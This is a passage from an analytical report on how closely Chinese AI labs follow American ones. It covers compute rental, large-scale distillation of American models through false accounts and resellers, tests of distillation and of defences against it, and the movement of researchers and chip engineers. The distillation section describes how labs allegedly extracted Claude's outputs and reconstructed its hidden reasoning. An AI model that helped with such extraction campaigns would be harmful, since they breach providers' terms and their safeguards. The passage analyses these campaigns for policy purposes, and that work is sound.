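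A compromise would be to license rentals for serving customers but not for training. This would preserve much of the revenue, and large pre-training runs would be fairly easy to detect because they use chips differently. Reasoning models make the two uses harder to distinguish, because much of their training looks like serving customers. Rhodium considers enforcement against smuggling and unregulated rental a precondition for either policy, since a Chinese laboratory has little reason to accept monitoring by Microsoft if it can rent the same chips unmonitored from someone else.

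## Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also buy answers from American models and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. They need only accounts, not export-controlled chips, to buy the answers, though they often get access through middlemen because companies such as Anthropic don't sell to China. Distillation has probably brought Chinese models a few months closer to the frontier. There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese laboratories do it on a large scale, but only weak evidence of how much it helps them.

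### What a weaker model learns

Distillation today means using a stronger model (the teacher) to produce training data for another (the student). A developer writes a large number of questions or tasks, sends them to the teacher, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to predict the good ones token by token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the term once referred only to training the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. Commercial providers don't reveal those probabilities.

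A correct final answer teaches the student model little about how to reach it, so developers also want the teacher's reasoning, which American companies often hide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Developers can also use a strong model to remove errors from training data and to grade the student's own attempts, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

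Copying an ability this way takes much less compute than discovering it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. If a weak model writes 20,000 tokens per attempt and solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it writes 20 million tokens for each correct solution. A teacher model that writes as much per attempt but succeeds half the time needs only 40,000 tokens, one five-hundredth as many. The developer copying the ability also avoids many of the failed experiments that the teacher's developers ran.

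The follower usually stays behind because it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. After each American release, it has to collect the new model's answers, train on them and test the result, and Epoch AI assumes about three months for a new training run alone. The student model also tends to be less capable than the model it learns from, especially if it is small. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

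A distilled model can overtake the model it learned from, because its developer can keep training it by other methods. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that distilled models are no longer always inferior, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

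### Ordinary use, broken terms and theft

Much distillation is uncontroversial. American laboratories distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and anyone can distil an open-weight model if its licence allows it. In China, distillation has spread well beyond the leading laboratories. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model.

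OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models. A customer who does so anyway breaks a contract, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University described the Chinese campaigns in those terms to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Toner (2026)). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. CNAS thinks that using false credentials may also amount to wire fraud and unauthorised computer access under American law.

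Someone who stole a model's weights would have the complete model and could run it, study it and train it further, with no loss of ability and no wait for a training run. The thief would still need enough chips to serve customers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND judged that laboratories could not yet reach that level and would probably need government help to do so.

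Laboratories have since improved their defences. CNAS reports that they have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to detect disloyal staff. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Copying an 800-gigabyte model at ten megabits a second, for example, would take more than a week. But Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and corporate spies, and did not claim that they would stop a state that singled it out.

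Such limits do little to protect research secrets, because a training method may fit on a few pages. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, much of it lawfully. The main accusations of 2026, however, concern the text that American models produced for their users, not stolen weights.

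### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has published three sets of them. An exchange is one request to Claude and its reply.

| Disclosure | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
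| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The September report attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) counts five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges in all. The September figure for Alibaba may include some of the exchanges reported in June, so adding the rows together could count those exchanges twice.

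Anthropic can see the prompts, payment details and network addresses, which makes its attributions more credible than an outsider's guess. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't check its records. Anthropic's count also depends on how well it separates distillation from ordinary use.

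Resellers known as transfer stations make that separation difficult. They buy or steal access to American models, often through thousands of false accounts, and sell it both to Chinese users who want help with coding or translation and to laboratories collecting training data. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts as a normal business expense.

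Other American companies report similar activity in less detail. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

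The agencies also say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement. That is a much stronger claim, and the number of tokens doesn't establish it. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to train V4-Pro, so a few billion could be anything from a useful addition to a decisive one, depending on what they taught the model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic's figures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

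In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, brought much of this evidence together in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). Its headline figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures. The report describes these as Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and warns that a narrowing gap doesn't prove that distillation is the cause.

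The accused companies have said little publicly about the charge. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report on the June accusation. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's embassy dismissed an earlier White House accusation as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to AsiaOne.

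Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the allegation of false accounts. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, but Chinese developers publish those models for others to use.

### What controlled tests show

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on questions with their final answers and training it on worked solutions from commercial models. The table gives the share of problems the model solved after each kind of training, on a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a harder set (MATH).

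| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini | 52–55% | 12–16% |

Worked solutions helped enormously on the easier problems but added at most five percentage points on the harder ones. The untrained model scored under 1 per cent, which suggests that it partly lacked the habit of working step by step. A model can learn that habit quickly from a teacher, but a leading Chinese model already has it and so would gain less.

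Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, may work better than distillation for a model that can already reason a little. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the best version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning reasons more accurately than the distilled version. The same was true of smaller models.

Epoch AI found only patchy broader evidence on distillation. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but not close it.

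A direct test would be to train a leading Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS points out that analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How much of the closeness it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne.

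The timing doesn't fit Washington's view well. In SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. According to the advisory, the campaigns began by late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period the agencies document best. Chinese laboratories may well have distilled earlier models too, but there is much less evidence of that.

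The number of exchanges each company is known to have had with Claude also doesn't match its success. In the February figures, MiniMax had nearly four times as many as Moonshot and almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek. Yet MiniMax made none of the Chinese models that were first to match an American record on Epoch's index from September 2024 onward, which all came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. This comparison is crude, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and a company may prefer to learn from GPT or Gemini.

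The number of exchanges can also be misleading, because their lengths vary. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. He calls DeepSeek's share negligible. He is probably right, because in many of its 150,000 exchanges DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, and a grade can be very short. If those exchanges had been as long as Lambert assumes, they would have produced 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

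CNAS argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't distil on this scale unless it was worthwhile. That is reasonable, but the benefit could still be small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, and a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions on chips would pay that for a small improvement.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he says that distilled answers mostly introduce a new behaviour, and that a laboratory must then do a lot of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, agrees that the biggest gains come from reinforcement learning.

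Even so, a small set of distilled examples can save a lot of compute. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward and learns nothing from trying. If the examples raise its success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20, it needs one-fiftieth as many attempts per success. The benefit should therefore be largest when a laboratory enters a field where American models are far ahead. Lambert gives research-level physics as an example.

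The dispute over Kimi K3 is partly about dates. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced only weeks later. Both may be right, since Moonshot could have been collecting data for its next model. Kimi K3 may also have learned from older American models.

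Fedasiuk himself credits Chinese laboratories with serious original work. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's method for coordinating swarms of agents as homegrown. He expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

### Splitting capability by source

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) try to separate what China developed itself from what it took from the United States. They count domestic compute, talent and data as homegrown. The American-derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models with the work itself. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and seems easier to fix than the rest.

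A newsletter post (mtslive, in *America First*) reports researcher Gavin Leech's attempt to estimate how much of Kimi K3's capability came from each source. The post calls the split a rough estimate and its own argument speculation without much empirical grounding. It suggests that someone start measuring how much each foreign model depends on public American ones.

Even better data would not yield a single percentage for distillation's contribution, because the sources of improvement reinforce each other. Suppose a laboratory's own reinforcement learning would raise a model's score by four points, training on American models' answers would raise it by two, and doing both would raise it by nine. Distillation then adds two points when used alone, but a laboratory that uses both methods would lose five points without it. Policymakers need the second number, and no published estimate provides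 it.

Epoch AI's guess can be converted roughly into months. If distillation is as useful as tripling compute, and compute and efficiency at the frontier together improve tenfold a year, then distillation saves nearly six months, and China's lag would be about twice as long without it. That estimate is probably too high for the leading laboratories, which are already good at reinforcement learning and could replace some of the lost data. A few months seems more likely, with a larger effect in agentic coding, which several of the campaigns targeted.

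### Measures against distillation

Washington began responding to distillation campaigns in April 2026. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. The next day, the White House issued a memorandum promising to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against laboratories that had built their models on "theft".

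According to a centre at Fudan University, the companies have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic and has tightened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers exploit most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

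That last aim is difficult. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of such defences on three benchmarks. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the student learned almost as well as it did without any defence, and sometimes better. The exception was hiding the teacher's reasoning, which made distillation less than half as effective on mathematics. The test used two related Qwen models and an attacker who did not try to get round the defences, so hiding the reasoning may work less well in practice.

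Detection also has gaps. When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its requests go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share them with the model's developer. A laboratory can also spread its requests over several providers so that none sees the whole campaign. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share warning signs without breaking antitrust or privacy law.

Export controls currently offer little help because BIS doesn't treat access to a model over a network as a controlled item, so putting a transfer station on the Entity List might not stop American companies from serving it. CNAS proposes an order under the president's emergency economic powers that would ban such services directly, followed by full sanctions if the campaigns continue. Lawfare doubts the White House plan will worry Chinese laboratories much. Lambert thinks it is nearly impossible to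 stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their best models.

Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February and nearly 200 million in September. The rise suggests the early measures weren't working, though better detection would also raise the count. A later fall would be just as ambiguous, since the laboratories might have become better at hiding their activity.

Prices at transfer stations would be a better sign of whether bans and sanctions are working, because resellers who have to replace accounts more often will charge more. If the measures work, Chinese laboratories would also pay more human experts to write training data. The Zyphra researcher thinks that China has plenty of people who could do this and that laboratories prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier. Cutting off answers from American models might therefore raise costs permanently but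 delay progress only for a while.

The best test of whether distillation keeps China close would use models that American companies keep from the public, because a Chinese laboratory can't easily distil a model that only a few trusted partners can use. If Chinese models match these as quickly as they match publicly available ones, distillation isn't the reason. If they take several months longer, mainly in the skills that the distillation campaigns targeted, Washington's view will look much stronger.

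## Training, keeping and attracting researchers

If American companies stopped Chinese laboratories from learning from their models, those laboratories would depend more on their own researchers. China gains researchers when its universities train them, when graduates stay, and when people who left come back. By one common count, China now has more leading AI researchers than the United States. China's researchers can reproduce most American advances within months, but they probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

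### Who trains, stays and returns

The usual way to count leading researchers is to look at who publishes at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled the authors and looked up their education and employers, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist applied the same method to 600 random papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines their results with figures for the earlier years from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

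| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Of those, based in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| Of those who also took a graduate degree abroad, back in China | 12% | Not given | 28% |
| All authors based in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| All authors based in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |

Training more people and keeping more of them contributed about equally to China's rise. Either change alone would have raised the share of all authors who were Chinese-educated and based in China from 11 per cent to just under 20 per cent, and together they raised it to about 34 per cent. Researchers who return from graduate study abroad add less. Three fifths of Chinese-educated authors in 2025 did their graduate study in China, so at most two fifths did it abroad. If 28 per cent of those who studied abroad came back,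 they make up no more than a sixth of the Chinese-educated authors working in China.

The number of American researchers may have grown even though their share fell, because NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the American group roughly doubled while the Chinese one grew about twelvefold. The Economist calculates that researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. But growth in China's share of all authors has already slowed, from 17 points between 2019 and 2022 to nine between 2022 and 2025.

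Counting authors is a poor way to find out who builds the best models. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and that many of the best American researchers work in secretive laboratories. Engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working together may never write a conference paper. Counting authors also gives equal weight to a student who ran one experiment and the person who had the main idea.

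Company staff lists avoid some of these problems. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory described half as being from China.

The current figures may also overstate the share of researchers who will stay in China, because many of them are young. China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas* follows Chinese-affiliated researchers who published at three leading conferences. Its 2015 cohort has 164 people and its 2025 cohort has 1,480. Many in the 2025 cohort have not yet had to choose where to work. A doctoral student in Beijing, for example, counts as having stayed but may take a job in California next year.

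### Chinese researchers in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, tested whether Chinese researchers are leaving the United States. Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 had a Chinese first degree and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still in the United States, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who went to China could be from about 6 to 17 per cent, but there was no mass return among this group. The result doesn't cover people who arrived after 2019 or never came.

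A headcount understates the effect of losing researchers like the ten who went to China. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023.

American institutions also rely on researchers who studied in China and stayed in the United States. Researchers with a first degree from China made up 27 per cent of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2019, 38 per cent in 2022 (according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*) and about 35 per cent in 2025. If all of them moved to China, its share of NeurIPS authors would rise from 37 to 48 per cent and the American share would fall from 32 to 21 per cent. There is no sign that this is about to happen, but no other movement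 of researchers could change the balance as much.

### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, which published the study, extended it to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could find, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could be from 41 to 65 per cent, depending on the careers of the other 85.

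This is good evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory largely from its own universities. But the most senior people have more foreign experience. Only ten of the 31 who appear on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each.

The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. That is compatible with the Hoover figures, because a short visit counts as an affiliation but doesn't lead to a degree. In the first study, Zegart and Johnston found that 63 per cent of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

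The study is much weaker evidence about whether America keeps the people it trains. It found that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and concluded that American institutions train researchers who leave. But these people had written papers for a Chinese company, so most were bound to be in China. A study of Google's Chinese-born staff would find that most had stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better guide because they started with people working in the United States and followed them wherever they went.

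### Policies that move people

China pays researchers to return. The Qiming Plan, a government recruitment programme, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. That is attractive to a young academic but small by the standards of leading AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Qiming Plan therefore probably does more for universities than for companies such as Moonshot, which can offer shares.

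In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from an employer. Few of China's leading AI researchers are foreign. The figures for 2025 imply that more than nine in ten NeurIPS authors based in China took their first degree there. Even if the K visa doubled the number of foreign researchers, the total number of researchers would grow only slightly.

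Beijing has also made it harder for researchers to leave. In 2025 MERICS noted reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad. On 15 September new rules allowed exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Taiwanese journalist 吳 relayed another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips abroad (*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, 2026).

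One reason for the restrictions was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, which Beijing forced Meta to undo. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg's report, says ambitious researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. The restrictions can keep a senior researcher in China, but they also work against the recruitment programmes, because anyone abroad who is thinking of returning must consider that their whole family could lose the freedom to travel if they succeed. Conference data will not show either effect for some years.

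American policy has also made the United States less attractive to researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays from 2018 onward, searches of researchers' phones and laptops at the border, and espionage cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of Chinese researchers at American universities, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* also cites cuts in research funding.

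In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for people applying from abroad. The fee was initially set to last a year. A leading AI company can easily pay that for someone it wants, but many universities and start-ups can't. Graduates of American universities who switched from a student visa without leaving the country were exempt. Chinese researchers usually take this route, so the fee hindered them less than the difficulty of getting a student visa did. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that reviving the inflow of foreign talent is the most important thing the United States can do to keep its lead.

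Yao Shunyu is the best-known recent returnee. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Princeton, worked at OpenAI, and then became Tencent's chief AI scientist (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). At a Beijing summit in January 2026, he said that part of the gap came from accumulated understanding, because OpenAI had started its work in 2022 and Chinese laboratories had started in 2023 (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Someone who has seen which approaches failed at OpenAI can save a new employer months of experiments, even without taking any documents.

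### Competition among Chinese laboratories

Ideas and people also move quickly within China. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (David Lin, 2026) describes an industry in which all the leading companies are within a two-hour flight of one another and poach each other's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. This helps the country as a whole, because a method that one company discovers soon improves the others' models.

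Published methods spread even faster. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter post based on conversations in Beijing, reports that some laboratories wait for DeepSeek's next open model because months of their own experiments may achieve less. People there also said that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were built on DeepSeek's designs, though the author couldn't verify this.

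The same post describes a market in training data. An American laboratory might pay a supplier $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples and one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese laboratories can then reportedly buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. If so, some of the gap in months is the time Chinese laboratories spend waiting for the exclusive period to end and then training on the data. The author warns that this is only part of the explanation. Moonshot, for example, did far more than copy when it trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion additional tokens of text and images.

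Relying on DeepSeek also has drawbacks. If most laboratories wait for its models, fewer teams explore new ways to build their own, and a delay at DeepSeek holds up the others. Poaching can cause such a delay. Some people who spoke to AI Proem blamed the loss of key staff for the late arrival of DeepSeek's next model in early 2026.

The competition also wastes money. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to David Lin. DeepSeek later permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 per cent. Customers benefit, but the laboratories have less to spend on chips and research. More than 30 provincial governments also back their own favourites, often in competition with one another. In 2025 MERICS found that enthusiasm among companies and local governments had left up to 80 per cent of newly built computing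 capacity unused.

Merging the leading laboratories would stop some of this duplication but wouldn't close the gap in computing power. Five developers with an average of 130,000 B300-equivalents have 650,000 between them, less than half as many as the average leading American developer. A merger would also remove the rivalry that pushes them to improve, and leave fewer teams to try unusual ideas.

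### Skill in place of chips

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* treats home-grown talent, rather than chips or subsidies, as central to the competition. The best evidence for this view comes from comparing Chinese companies. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting, according to which DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them only two months old. The average leading Chinese developer has about 325,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's models still compete with those of much richer companies, although those companies need many of their chips to serve customers.

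Researchers who are short of chips also develop useful habits. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the Beijing summit that a shortage forces laboratories to design their models and computing systems together, which those with plenty of chips have little reason to do. His team tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on one with seven billion. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, the smaller experiment needs about a fifteenth as much compute.

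DeepSeek gives its researchers unusual freedom. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports from the same minutes that they rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves. But they can pursue those projects only while chips are available.

Better judgement about which experiments to run can only partly make up for running fewer of them. Suppose an American laboratory can run 1,000 experiments and 5 per cent of them produce a useful improvement, for a total of 50. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute can run 100 experiments of the same size, so half of them would have to succeed to match that total. A very good team might double the usual success rate, but a tenfold advantage in judgement over OpenAI or Anthropic is hard to believe, especially when those companies employ many researchers from the same Chinese universities.

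Chinese developers are probably further behind in chips available for research than in total chips. Lin Junyang said that serving customers already uses the vast majority of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others put huge amounts into next-generation research. If a Chinese developer has 130,000 B300-equivalents and uses 80 per cent of them for customers, it has 26,000 left for research. If an American developer has 1.37 million and uses half for customers, it has 685,000 left, 26 times as many.

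According to minutes of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that differences in computing power explain all the differences in talent, models and applications. The claim about talent is partly plausible, because researchers learn how to train very large models by doing it, and the best ones want to work where they can. But Liang was also asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its funding round days after the remarks spread.

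The figures in the minutes are at least consistent with his claim. By these figures, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and has about a twentieth of their computing power. That fraction presumably refers to training, because the gap in total chips is far larger. If the frontier improves tenfold a year, a laboratory with a twentieth of the compute and equally good methods would be about 16 months behind, which is within Liang's range.

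The same calculation suggests that superior talent across China as a whole explains only a limited part of how closely its laboratories follow the frontier. If the frontier improves tenfold a year, a tenfold shortage of compute would put them a year behind, but they trail by only six to eight months. They must therefore make up for a two- to threefold shortage of compute without more chips, or a three- to fivefold shortage if the frontier improves fivefold a year. Distillation and published methods could account for much of that. Both require skilled researchers, so talent is better seen as a condition for catching up quickly than as a replacement for chips.

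At the summit, Lin Junyang said a Chinese company had a 20 per cent chance of being the world's best in three to five years, and called that estimate very optimistic. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening, because American companies keep so much of their work private. Yao was more hopeful but said that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. He said they can work out a proven method within months, but few try to solve open problems such as continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after training.

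Culture and the shortage of chips may each explain part of that caution. A failed experiment uses up a larger share of a laboratory's computing power when it has few chips, so such a laboratory has reason to favour methods that others have proved. If the shortage is a cause, more chips would lead to bolder research even with the same people. Different managers could also make Chinese laboratories more adventurous, as DeepSeek's example suggests, since Yao finds that research culture differs more among American laboratories than between the two countries.

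### Chip engineers

China is short of computing power partly because it is short of experienced chip engineers. These engineers learn much of what they know by running a factory, where they find out which small changes in temperature, chemicals or alignment reduce defects. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model in hours or days, while SMIC's engineers can check some steps quickly but must wait about eight months for a finished Ascend chip.

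Hiring someone who has already solved a problem elsewhere saves more time in chipmaking than in AI research. Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC and Samsung before he became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, and SMIC reached 7 nanometres five years later. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build China's EUV prototype, and that recruiters had offered experts abroad signing bonuses of three to five million yuan. The American licence rule of October 2022 on supporting Chinese chip plants doesn't bind Taiwanese, Korean or Dutch engineers unless they are also American citizens or residents.

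But a few experts can't replace a whole industry. ASML depends on specialist suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other parts, each with its own experienced staff.

China also needs people who understand both chips and models. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked Lin Junyang whether AI models would still use the transformer, their basic design, in three years, the time a new chip would take. He couldn't say, and neither team understood the other's work well enough to go on. The transformer remained standard, and he told the summit that he regretted not pushing the chip team harder. Chan says export controls have since pushed Chinese laboratories to work with Huawei and Cambricon on fitting models and chips together, which could make each scarce chip more useful but won't increase the number that SMIC can make.

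## Pressure on the countries that enforce the controls together

China would need fewer engineers and tools of its own if foreign companies could sell it more equipment. The United States can't prevent those sales alone, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany make many of the things China most needs. Beijing has several ways to press those countries and has used most of them, but so far it has gained more from Washington than from Washington's allies. At the end of 2026, an American bill was straining the coalition more than anything else.

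### What each country supplies

American companies make almost half of the world's chipmaking equipment, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies together make about 90 per cent. If American firms alone stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could still buy from slightly more than half the market. The market shares come from *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* by American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced chips and tools to China.

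| Country | Main supplies | China's replacement so far |
|---|---|---|
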